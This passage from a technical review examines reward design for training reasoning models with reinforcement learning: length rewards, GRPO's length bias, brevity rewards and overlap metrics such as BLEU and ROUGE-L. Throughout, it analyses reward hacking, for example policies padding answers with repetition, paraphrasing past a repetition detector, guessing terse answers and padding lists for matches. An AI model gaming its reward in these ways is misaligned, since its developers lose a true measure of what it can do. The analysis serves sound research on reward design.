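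Because two different models wrote the solutions, the styles differed in more than length. In another experiment, the researchers compared long chains from QwQ with long chains they assembled from separately prompted parts, such as solution steps and reflections. After reinforcement learning, the QwQ chains led to 59.4% on MATH-500 and the assembled chains to 52.4%, so the content of a long chain matters too.

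A single model's longer answers are often worse than its shorter ones. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers to 500 MATH problems. Correct answers averaged about 5,000 characters and wrong ones about 8,200. The researchers suspect that hard problems explain the gap, because they require more text and lead to more errors. The base model's wrong answers were also about 1.7 times as long as its correct ones, so reinforcement learning did not create the gap.

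A fairer test compares answers to the same problem, which holds difficulty fixed. Liu and colleagues took problems on which R1-Zero sometimes re-examined its work, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that included self-reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the problems, the reflective answers were no more accurate. However, this comparison tests reflection, not length itself. A model may also reflect more often when an attempt is already going badly, which would make reflection look less useful than it is.

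### The cosine length reward

Yeo and colleagues first trained two models with a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer. Chains grew until many reached the limit of the 16,000-token context window, and accuracy then declined, at one point almost to zero. To control the growth, the researchers designed a reward in which a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. Among correct answers, shorter chains earn more, and among wrong answers, longer chains earn more. The higher reward for long wrong answers was intended to make the policy produce longer chains when it is unlikely to succeed.

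For an answer of $L$ tokens, the reward is

$$R(L)=r_L+\tfrac12\,(r_0-r_L)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right),$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ the reward at the maximum length $L_{\max}$. Correct and wrong answers have separate values of $r_0$ and $r_L$. In one of their main experiments, the values were 2 and 1 for correct answers and −10 and 0 for wrong ones, with a limit of 14,336 tokens.

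| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.0 | −10.0 |
| 3,584 | 1.9 | −8.5 |
| 7,168 | 1.5 | −5.0 |
| 10,752 | 1.1 | −1.5 |
| Just under 14,336 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

An answer that reaches the limit gets −10, whether or not it is correct.

Length can change the reward by up to 1 point for a correct answer and up to 10 points for a wrong one. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ regardless of answer length. Moving from very short to very long answers then lowers its expected reward by $p$ points through correct answers and raises it by $10(1-p)$ points through wrong ones. The net change is positive whenever $p$ is below 10/11, or about 91%, so on those problems the policy can raise its expected reward by adding useless text.

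The cosine reward stabilised training. Length and accuracy fluctuated less than under the plain reward, and scores on other benchmarks improved. But with enough training, the policy began to lengthen its chains on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was exploring fewer approaches. Low training accuracy increased the upward pressure on length and led to more repetition, as expected from the calculation above. Under a version that gave longer correct answers more reward, length grew explosively.

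### Penalising repetition

Their remedy was a penalty on repeated sequences of $N$ tokens. A program checks the answer for sequences of that length that have occurred before, and gives each token in the repeated copy a penalty $P$. In the experiment with the values above, $N$ was 40 and $P$ was −0.05. The cosine reward gives a wrong answer at most about 0.0011 points for an additional token, so the penalty for a copied token is about 45 times the most it can gain.

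Yeo and colleagues applied the repetition penalty to the repeated tokens instead of subtracting a total at the end. They also gave the penalty its own discount factor, which controls how much later penalties count toward a token. With a factor of 0.999, a penalty 500 tokens later counts for 61% of its value, and with 0.99, less than 1%. MATH-500 accuracy was 55.7% without discounting and 58.0% with a factor of 0.999 for the repetition penalty. Overall, adding the penalty shortened the chains and improved benchmark results.

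Discounting the correctness reward had the opposite effect. With a factor of 0.99 for both rewards, accuracy fell to 47.9%, below the 50.4% from before reinforcement learning. Stronger discounting also made "alternatively" more frequent, because the policy abandoned an approach as soon as it did not lead quickly to an answer. Counting such words is an unreliable way to measure good reasoning, since "alternatively" had become rarer when the policy was repeating itself but more common here as accuracy fell.

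The penalty catches only exact copies of 40 tokens or more. A policy could avoid the penalty by restating the same point in new words or changing one word in every 40, much as the policy that Cheng and colleagues trained got past their repetition detector.

### The length incentive in GRPO's loss

The cosine reward deliberately treats long wrong answers more leniently than short ones. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO's loss does the same by accident, even when the reward depends only on correctness. Without the clipping that limits each update, GRPO maximises

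$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\hat A_i$ is its advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy sampled the answer. The source of the incentive is the factor $1/|y_i|$, which divides an answer's advantage among its tokens.

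If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also encourages short correct answers more than long ones.

The incentive is to be brief when right and long when wrong, not to be long in general. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so if long and short answers to a question are right equally often, the pushes on each length cancel out on average. A policy can follow this incentive only to the extent that it can predict, while writing, that an attempt is likely to fail, and the difficulty of a problem probably signals this.

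The corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,\big(r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big).$$

In practice, the program divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its answer. Dropping the standard deviation corrects a separate distortion, the extra weight on questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

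Liu and colleagues compared the two losses by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had started to level off. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on five benchmarks, with similar overall accuracy. A version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining behaved the same way. Some growth in length therefore remains without the faulty division, and it may reflect useful reasoning.

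*RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares two versions of a simpler alternative to GRPO, one trained only on correct answers and the other on both correct and incorrect ones. The second version wrote longer answers, as the explanation predicts.

PPO implementations can have the same problem as GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations and found that all of them divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Yeo and colleagues used one of the five, OpenRLHF, so part of the growth they observed under the plain reward may have come from the loss.

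Correcting the loss saves tokens but doesn't seem to make models more accurate. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on only correct or only incorrect answers, with and without the correction. In all four comparisons across two competition benchmarks, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points lower with the correction, though some of these differences may be noise. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Dr. GRPO for runs in which answers grow longer while accuracy stays flat.

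### When short answers replace reasoning

Long chains are expensive, so developers also reward brevity. The model Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a well-known example. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, write its length term for an answer of length $L_i$ as

$$\lambda_i=0.5-\frac{L_i-L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}}-L_{\text{shortest}}},$$

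where the shortest and longest answers are those in the same group. A correct answer gets $1+\alpha\lambda_i$, while a wrong one gets $\alpha\min(0,\lambda_i)$. Long answers lose reward in both cases, but a short wrong answer gets no bonus.

Even so, the formula can favour guessing. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and a policy is right 60% of the time when it writes a long chain and 10% of the time when it guesses. If these are the longest and shortest answers in the group, a long chain gets 0.5 when right and −0.5 when wrong, an average of 0.1. A guess gets 1.5 when right and 0 when wrong, an average of 0.15. The pressure to shorten answers also doesn't fade as they shrink, because the formula rescales lengths within each group. The gap between 8 and 12 tokens can matter as much as the gap between 8,000 and 12,000.

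In Wang and colleagues' GRPO runs with added length rewards, the reward kept rising while the answers shrank drastically, a failure they call length collapse. A policy trained with the cosine reward wrote only the final answer to an inequality problem. They describe this as rote memorisation, though one correct answer without working can't establish that. They also observed training collapse, in which reward and length fell together.

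The table gives average accuracy and length in tokens on five benchmarks. The last row is the method that the researchers propose.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 39.3% (745) | 15.9% (697) |
| With cosine reward | 33.7% (463) | 9.5% (9) |
| With Kimi reward | 35.9% (424) | 13.3% (98) |
| With conciseness reward | 42.5% (597) | 16.4% (425) |

With the cosine reward, Llama's answers averaged nine tokens, too few to include any reasoning. Its average accuracy of 9.5% across five benchmarks overstates its ability, because one of them, GPQA, has four-option multiple-choice questions, and the policy's 25.8% there is about what guessing would produce. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 28.8% to 10.0%.

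The direction of this collapse is surprising because, with the values that Yeo and colleagues used, the cosine reward penalises short wrong answers most, so a policy that is usually wrong should write more. Wang and colleagues don't report their values, which may have been quite different. An error in the formula could also explain the collapse. Both papers print the cosine function with $r_0$ and $r_L$ in the wrong order, so a literal implementation would give an answer of length zero the reward intended for the maximum length. With Yeo and colleagues' values, long wrong answers would then lose up to 10 points and short ones almost nothing. It is unclear from the papers whether either team's code contained this error.

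### Rewarding concision only in correct answers

The proposed remedy replaces the token count with a learned score and applies it only to correct answers. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rate solutions from 0.1 to 1 for avoiding repetition, leaving out irrelevant steps and using few tokens. They then trained a smaller model to predict the ratings. The reward is

$$\hat R_i=R_i\,\big[1+\alpha\,c_i\,(s+d)\big],$$

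where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ is the conciseness score. The coefficient $s$ shrinks during training. The coefficient $d$ rises from 1 to about 2.7 with the share of correct answers in the group, so concision counts for less on hard questions.

As in GR3, multiplication gives wrong answers no bonus for being short, but a policy can still trade accuracy for concision. Suppose half of a group's answers are wordy, with a score of 0.1, and right 60% of the time, and the other half are terse, with a score of 1, and right 40% of the time. At the start of training, with $\alpha=1$, a correct wordy answer gets 1.26 and a correct terse one gets 3.65. Wordy answers average 0.76 and terse ones 1.46, so training would favour the less accurate style.

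The benchmark results are consistent with a small trade of this kind. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers report a relative accuracy increase of 8.1% (3.2 points) and 19.9% fewer tokens than with the correctness reward alone. The accuracy gain comes entirely from GPQA and AMC23, and on AMC23 it amounts to five of 40 problems. Accuracy fell on the two largest benchmarks, from 78.2% to 76.0% on MATH-500 and from 39.2% to 37.7% on OlympiadBench.

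An ablation gives better evidence for making the conciseness reward conditional on correctness. When the researchers added the conciseness score to the correctness reward instead of multiplying the two, the correctness reward on validation problems dropped by 9.8%. The condition therefore prevents a sizable loss of accuracy, although it doesn't guarantee that accuracy won't fall.

### Comparing correct answers with one another

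Mu and colleagues restrict the length reward further, to problems that the policy already solves at least 75% of the time. They started from a weakness of GRPO, which is that the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is zero. In a common set of 40,000 mathematics problems, only 46.9% had both right and wrong answers among eight attempts.

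On the easy problems, their relative length reward compares each correct answer with the mean length $\bar L$ of the correct answers in its group:

$$R_i=1+\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar L-L_i}{500},\,-0.5,\,1\right).$$

(The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which contradicts its own description.) The clip function keeps the length term between −0.5 and 1. If three correct answers have 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0.5, so even the longest earns more than a wrong answer, which gets 0. When every answer is correct, length provides the whole training signal, this time by design.

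The researchers applied the length reward to DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning. With sampling capped at 8,000 tokens during training, average answer length on four benchmarks fell by 25.8%, from 6,057 to 4,492 tokens, and accuracy stayed close to the original. The cap alone shortened answers by only 5.6%. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the length reward lowered average accuracy from 62.8% to 60.8% and MATH-500 accuracy by 3.7 points.

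Accuracy held up partly because the researchers considered only versions of the model that had lost no more than one point on a validation set, then reported the one with the shortest answers. They also stopped training after 400 updates because further training reduced performance.

### Penalising the steps that add little

All of these rewards treat an answer as a whole, so a necessary derivation and a pointless restatement count equally towards its length. CoLD's penalty does the same within a single step. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes SWAP, a method that distributes the penalty according to how much each step contributes.

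SWAP divides a chain into blocks of roughly equal length. After each block, it computes $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to the known correct answer. A block makes progress if it raises this value above every earlier one:

$$\Delta_k=\max\Big(0,\ \ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big).$$

The target length is the median length of the correct answers in the group. An answer of length $L$ above the target gets a total penalty of $P=\lambda(L-L_{\text{target}})/L_{\text{target}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Each block bears a share $w_k$ of the penalty, and its reward is

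$$r_k=\Delta_k-P\,w_k,\qquad w_k\propto e^{-(\ell_k-\ell_{k-1})/\tau}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how unevenly the penalty is divided among blocks. With $\lambda=1$, a 1,500-token answer with a target of 1,000 tokens has a penalty of 0.5. With $\tau=1$, if the first of three blocks raises the log-probability by 1 and the others leave it unchanged, the penalty is 0.08 for the first block and 0.21 for each of the others. These step rewards affect training only when the final answer is correct.

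Li and colleagues tested SWAP on two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The table compares SWAP's average accuracy and token counts on five mathematics benchmarks with those of two methods that control the length of the whole answer. Laser-D adapts its target length to a problem's difficulty, while L1-Max uses a token budget.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.7% (9,775) | 64.2% (8,283) |
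| L1-Max | not reported | 59.0% (3,270) |
| Laser-D | 50.8% (5,726) | 66.7% (4,573) |
| SWAP | 53.4% (3,486) | 66.8% (4,072) |

SWAP clearly beats Laser-D on both accuracy and token count for the smaller model. For the larger model, its accuracy is nearly the same as Laser-D's, but it uses 11% fewer tokens. The advantage of penalising individual steps may therefore shrink as models improve, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. L1-Max produced the shortest answers but lowered the larger model's accuracy by five points.

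The progress measure has its own weaknesses. A check that confirms a correct result adds no progress, so SWAP treats it much like padding, even though checking can catch mistakes on other problems. A policy might also gain credit by stating a likely answer before justifying it.

Shorter chains probably did not cause SWAP's gain in accuracy. Mu and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same problems with a reward for correctness alone, and its accuracy rose by 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 8.3 on AMC23. SWAP's gains were 7.2 and 8.3 points. The two teams' test setups differ, but ordinary reinforcement learning could account for most of the improvement. SWAP kept the improvement while removing nearly two thirds of the tokens, which suggests that much of the original model's text was unnecessary on these problems.

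## Overlap with a reference solution as a reward

Length rewards don't depend on an answer's content. One simple way to account for content is to compare the answer with a stored reference solution and reward shared wording. This requires no preference labels or trained reward model, and it works in subjects where a program can't check the final answer. But the reward measures overlap directly, so the overlap shortcut is built in rather than learned from training data.

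### How BLEU and ROUGE-L count matches

The two usual measures are older than modern language models. Researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation and ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries. ROUGE-L, a widely used variant, starts from the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If the LCS has $\ell$ words, the answer $a$ words and the reference $m$ words, then

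$$P=\frac{\ell}{a},\qquad R=\frac{\ell}{m},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\ell}{a+m}.$$

Precision ($P$) is the share of the answer's words that match, and recall ($R$) is the share of the reference's words that the answer covers.

BLEU counts matching sequences of one to four consecutive words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with repeated sequences counting at most as often as they occur there. Then

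$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\min\!\left(1,\,e^{\,1-m/a}\right)\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The first factor is the brevity penalty, which lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference. Without it, a single matching phrase could get a perfect score.

Suppose the reference solution is "3 apples cost 6 dollars so one apple costs 2 dollars". A wrong answer copies this sentence but ends in "3 dollars", while a correct one reads "divide 6 by 3 to get 2 dollars each".

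| Answer | Correct | BLEU | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy ending in "3 dollars" | no | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| "divide 6 by 3 to get 2 dollars each" | yes | 0 | 0.30 |

The wrong answer shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference in the same order, while the correct answer shares only three. The correct answer's BLEU score is zero because it has no three-word sequence in common with the reference, although some programs add small constants to avoid exact zeros. One could defend giving the wrong answer partial credit, since its set-up is sound and only the last number is off, but it is much harder to defend giving it three times the score of a correct solution.

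An error lowers the reward even less in longer solutions. One wrong number in a 200-word solution lowers ROUGE-L by 0.005, while expressing a ten-word sentence in entirely different words lowers it by 0.05, ten times as much.

### What happened to summarisers trained on ROUGE

Researchers optimised text-overlap measures before the current reasoning models existed. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles with ROUGE-L as the reward. The version trained on this reward alone got high ROUGE scores, but people found its summaries less readable than those of a model trained the usual way, on next-word prediction. Combining the two kinds of training fixed much of the problem.

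Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with learned reward models in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They used best-of-$n$ sampling, which let them increase the optimisation pressure by drawing more candidate summaries. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, human-judged quality peaked sooner and at a clearly lower level than when they used a reward model. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall in quality for learned rewards.

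### Where BLEU works well

The best evidence for using overlap as a reward comes from instruction following, where prompts are ordinary requests for explanations, advice or drafts. *BLEUBERI* (2025) found that, given good reference answers, BLEU agreed with human preferences about as well as strong reward models. Policies trained with GRPO using BLEU as the reward were competitive with policies trained on a learned reward model, and human evaluators rated the two kinds of output about equally good.

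A plausible reason for this success is that the quality of a reply to a request for travel tips depends on many things at once, such as the places it covers, its level of detail and its format. A reply that shares many words with a good reference is probably good too, and a single wrong word rarely ruins it. In a calculation, however, one wrong digit can make the whole answer wrong, and BLEU gives that digit no more weight than any other word.

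The standard of success also differs. On an open-ended request, a policy that learns the style of a capable model's reference answers may well please a human reader, which is a real improvement, but on a mathematics problem that style is worth nothing if the derivation is wrong. The result therefore shows that overlap can be a useful reward where preference is the goal, but it provides little evidence about whether overlap can distinguish sound from unsound reasoning.

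### A bonus for resembling the worked solution

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaPO*, apply overlap to the reasoning itself. With a plain 0-or-1 reward, an attempt that fails at the last step earns as little as a complete fabrication. To separate the two, they add the ROUGE-L F1 between the policy's reasoning and the reference solution to the reward for correctness, together with a term for correct formatting:

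$$R=R_{\text{correct}}+\lambda R_{\text{format}}+\beta\,F_1.$$

Adding the bonus to a correctness reward limits the damage. In the apples example, the wrong copy scores higher than the right answer only if $\beta$ exceeds about 1.6. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the bonus determines which ones the policy is trained to imitate, so an original approach that nearly succeeds gets a lower reward than a failed copy of the standard method. When every answer is right, the bonus favours conventional wording.

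Their traces run to thousands of tokens, which also keeps F1 low. If a 4,000-token trace contained every token of a 300-token reference in order, its F1 would be only 0.14. At 8,000 tokens, the maximum is 0.07. A very long trace is also likely to contain many of the reference's common words in the right order by chance. At these lengths, the bonus may therefore act largely as a mild length penalty and only weakly as a measure of reasoning quality.

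The paper also introduces a new way to compute advantages, which compares each answer with every other answer in the group instead of with the group's mean. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 75.4% with GRPO to 76.5% with LambdaPO for Qwen3-4B, and from 55.4% to 56.4% for the similar-sized Phi-4-mini. Yuan and colleagues credit these gains to the pairwise comparisons. They report a separate gain from the ROUGE-L bonus on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but only in a chart. They didn't test whether the trained policies copied phrases from typical solutions, so it's unclear whether the bonus led to better intermediate steps or just more conventional ones.

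On one geometry problem in the paper, the GRPO policy repeated its reasoning for about 8,000 tokens without finishing, while the LambdaPO policy solved the problem in about 4,000. The researchers attribute the shorter solution to the pairwise method. But if only the LambdaPO run had the ROUGE-L bonus, the bonus could also have shortened the solution, because it halves when the length doubles.

### Short answers in medicine

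Overlap rewards are more common when final answers are too varied for a simple check. In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, some of which needed free-text answers. They first tried BLEU but soon found a case where it failed. The reference answer was a full sentence stating that the fetus weighs about six times as much as the placenta at term, a ratio of 6:1. The policy answered "6:01", evidently the same ratio, and got a BLEU score of 0.01.

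The answer's length is a bigger problem than its odd format. The reference has 20 words, so the brevity penalty for a one-word answer is $e^{-19}$, less than one hundred-millionth, and even a correctly formatted "6:1" would score almost zero. To earn a high BLEU reward, the policy would have to put the ratio in a sentence much like the reference's, even though the extra words add no medical information.

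The team therefore switched to scoring answers with ROUGE-L, with a word-matching measure they call "exact match", or with the average of the two. An answer earned 1 point if its score passed a threshold and lost 1 point otherwise. The threshold for ROUGE-L alone was 40 out of 100. In the apples example, this rule would give the wrong copy +1 and the right answer −1. A threshold removes small differences between good answers, but if the scores rank a wrong answer above a right one, it can also label the wrong one correct and the right one incorrect.

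The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Reward in training | ROUGE-L score | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.2 | 52.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.3 | 61.5 |
| Exact match | 24.1 | 61.8 |
| Average of both | 39.7 | 69.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the average works best, and that exact match alone makes the policy overfit to a small set of short answers. But every score in the table comes from a measure that also served as a reward. A policy that learned to phrase its answers like those in the dataset would improve on both measures even if its answers were no more medically accurate.

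Two other figures suggest that phrasing plays a large part. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, beat the untrained 3-billion-parameter model by 44.6% to 27.0% on multiple-choice questions but lost by 41.5 to 52.9 on exact match. The exact-match scores are also higher than the ROUGE-L scores. Identical texts get a perfect ROUGE-L score, so exact match must give credit to some answers that aren't identical to the reference.

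Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, reward answers to questions about medical images with a mixture:

$$R=0.35\,(\mathrm{BLEU}_1+\mathrm{ROUGE}_1)+0.3\,\mathrm{BERTScore}.$$

$\mathrm{BLEU}_1$ and $\mathrm{ROUGE}_1$ count single words. BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can count as matches. The reference answers average only about five tokens, which avoids the length mismatch that made BLEU fail in Med-U1.

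Overlap rewards can also misjudge short answers, because the diagnosis often depends on a single word. If the reference is "left lower lobe", the answer "right lower lobe" names the wrong lung but matches two of the three words and gets 0.47 of a possible 0.70 from the word-counting terms. "The lower part of the left lung" is correct but gets only about 0.24 from the same terms. BERTScore should raise the second answer's score, but it may also rate the first highly, since "left" and "right" occur in very similar contexts.

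After training on multiple-choice questions and then on open ones, the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 54.2% on closed questions from five outside benchmarks, compared with 49.0% for ordinary GRPO. This is better evidence than the open-question scores, which Rui and colleagues calculated with the same three measures they rewarded. But their ablation varies the model size, the training data and the order of training while keeping the reward's components fixed, so it can't show whether BLEU and ROUGE helped.

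### Matching a table to the question

An overlap reward can do without a reference solution if the question itself indicates which evidence matters. Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards*, study models that answer questions about a table by filtering rows, selecting columns and so on until only the relevant part remains. Their measure, TABROUGE, writes each intermediate table $T$ out as text in the form "header is value" and compares it with the question $Q$:

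$$r=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(Q,T)}{|T|}.$$

This is ROUGE-L's precision. A table that keeps the columns named in the question and drops everything else gets a high score.

The researchers used TABROUGE mainly without training, to give the model feedback after each step and to choose among several attempts. In a pilot study with GPT-4.1-nano on three benchmarks, average accuracy was 48.5% without feedback, 50.4% with BERTScore and 65.9% with standard ROUGE-L. Embedding-based measures like BERTScore cut off long tables and represent exact numbers imprecisely, so literal matching is an advantage for this task.

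They describe three ways in which the measure can fail:

- **Paraphrase.** The table may express the evidence in other words than the question, or in other units. In 1,063 tests with such changes, the score never ranked a wrong table above the correct one.
- **Echo columns.** A model can add a column that repeats the question's words. In the trajectories they checked, this raised the reward only once, by 0.013, or about 7% of the average gap between correct and wrong tables.
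- **Renamed or distracting columns.** Changing column names or adding misleading ones reversed the ranking in 0.8% of 275 pairs.

Kwok and colleagues argue that echo columns don't raise the score because repeated words increase the numerator and the denominator at the same rate. This isn't true in general. If 4 of a table's 40 words match, the score is 0.10. Adding four words from the question that the table lacked raises it to 8/44, or 0.18, because adding equal amounts to both parts of a fraction below 1 makes it larger. Repeating a word from the question fails to help only if that word already matches. The low failure rates are therefore reassuring for models that never trained on the score, but a policy in reinforcement learning has thousands of attempts in which to discover such a column.

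In a small training experiment, using TABROUGE as the GRPO reward raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 32.7% to 77.6% on WikiTableQuestions and from 25.3% to 58.2% on MMQA. On MMTU, where memory problems halved the training time, accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 41.3%, which is less than the paper's margin of error for its samples. Because these are accuracies and not overlap scores, they are evidence that the reward was useful over a few hundred updates. It helps that the score is applied to the evidence the model selects, since it can't be used to check what the model concludes from that evidence. The answer to "how many games?", for example, is a number that the question doesn't contain.

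### How overlap can reward extra words

A reward based on recall alone encourages padding, because extra words can add matches but never remove them. An answer that contains all 11 words of the apples reference in order, scattered among 100 others, has a recall of 1. Its precision is only 0.10 and its F1 is 0.18, so including precision in the reward removes most of the incentive to pad.

F1 still leaves some incentive to add words. Because F1 is $2\ell/(a+m)$, adding one word raises the expected score whenever its chance of extending the match is greater than half the current F1. The correct apples answer has an F1 of 0.30, so adding any word with more than a 15% chance of extending the match raises its expected score. This threshold is lowest for answers that least resemble the reference, so a policy with little idea of the expected solution gains most from adding likely words.

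Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, observed this kind of padding in training. Their policy is given a video clip and lists the emotions that a person in it shows, using any words. The reward compares the list with human labels. It first sorts the words into groups of related emotions, so that a policy isn't penalized for writing "joyful" where the label is "happy". Matching therefore depends more on meaning than on spelling, but the incentive to pad is the same. Extra synonyms don't lower the reward because they belong to a group that is already on the list, and each further word is another chance of a match. The policy learned to write long lists full of redundant emotions.

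The researchers tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward when the policy lists more words ($a$) than the human label contains ($m$).

| Penalty factor | 4 label words, 8 listed | 1 label word, 2 listed |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(a-m+1)$ | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| $m/a$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\log m/\log a$ | 0.67 | 0 |

Lian and colleagues present the logarithmic version as the most lenient, which is true for the longer labels. But when the label is a single word, the numerator is $\log 1=0$, so one extra word reduces the reward to zero.

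All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. With $m/a$, for example, a fifth word increases the reward only if it raises the match score by more than a quarter, which an extra synonym can't do. The score on a test set fell from 68.4 without a penalty to between 67.6 and 68.1 with one, and the first penalty also made the reward deteriorate. The small drop in test score probably overstates the loss, because the test uses the same generous matching that rewarded padding.

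This remedy relies on a label whose length is meaningful, such as a list of emotions. A sound derivation can be much longer or shorter than the reference solution, and penalising every word beyond the reference's length would discourage a policy from explaining a step that the reference skips.

### The probability of the reference answer

A softer comparison uses the policy's token probabilities instead of counting words. After the policy has written its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$, a program replaces the policy's final answer with the reference answer $y^*$ and records the probability that the policy assigns to each token of $y^*$. If the reasoning leads to the right answer, these probabilities should be high.

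For short answers there is a neat justification. Suppose that only one string counts as correct. Then the chance that the policy would write it after this reasoning is

$$\pi(y^*\mid x,z)=\prod_{i=1}^{|y^*|}p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token. This is exactly the average reward that a 0-or-1 check would give if the policy wrote its final answer many times after the same reasoning. VeriFree (2025), a method for training without a verifier, uses this product as its reward. NOVER (2025) uses perplexity, which falls as the average log-probability per token rises.

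A product can collapse because of one unexpected token, and long answers contain many chances for that. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, note that VeriFree restricts itself to reference answers of fewer than seven tokens for this reason. They take the mean instead:

$$r=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y^*|}p_i.$$

If the probabilities of three tokens change from (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), their product becomes five times as large, while their mean only rises from 0.54 to 0.55. With the mean as the reward, using a synonym for one word of the reference therefore lowers the reward only slightly.

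Some reference answers are easy to guess without any reasoning. "Yes" may get a high probability whatever the policy has written before it. RLPR therefore subtracts a second score, $r'$, which is the mean probability of the reference answer when the policy has to give it straight away:

$$\hat r=\mathrm{clip}(r-r',\,0,\,1).$$

The result is the improvement due to the reasoning. It makes rewards comparable between questions and gives little reward for answers the policy has already memorized. Memorization is a more serious problem when test problems leak into the training data.

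Within GRPO, however, subtracting $r'$ does not change the advantages by itself, because $r'$ is the same for every answer to a question and GRPO already subtracts the group's mean. Only the clipping changes the advantages. If four answers have $r$ values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 and $r'$ is 0.5, their final rewards are 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. The last two, whose reasoning made the right answer less likely, get the same reward, so the policy no longer learns to prefer one over the other.

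Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. They left out questions on which the rewards hardly differed, because these tend to be too easy or too hard. The table shows accuracy on two sets of scientific and mathematical problems.

| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| RLPR | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Without subtracting $r'$ | 52.7% | 54.1% |
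| Without leaving out questions | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Product instead of mean | 33.5% | 34.2% |

Using the mean matters far more than the other two features, and with the product the policy ended up worse than before training. On seven benchmarks, RLPR averaged 53.6%, against 52.6% for a rule-based check on the final answer and 49.4% for the researchers' own run of VeriFree. The lead over the rule-based check was similar for a small Gemma model and larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 3.8 points. These benchmarks test whether answers are correct, so the evidence is much stronger than for the medical rewards.

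The researchers also measured how well the reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. People labelled eight answers to each of 100 questions, 50 of which were mathematical. On the general questions, a rule-based checker ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one only 61% of the time (counting ties as half), mainly because it rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. A model trained to verify answers scored 69%, and the probability reward scored higher than both. On mathematics, the rule-based checker reached 95%, which leaves little room for improvement. Adding the probability reward to it during mathematical training raised TheoremQA accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered Minerva accuracy by 1.0 point.

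The reward showed no sign of length bias. Its rank correlation with answer length averaged −0.06 and was statistically significant for only 8% of the questions, where about 5% would be expected by chance. With just eight answers per question, the test could easily miss a moderate correlation, but the average near zero makes a general preference for long answers unlikely. The answers came from a model that had not trained on this reward, so the test can't rule out that a policy trained on it would learn to exploit length.

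### What the softer form leaves open

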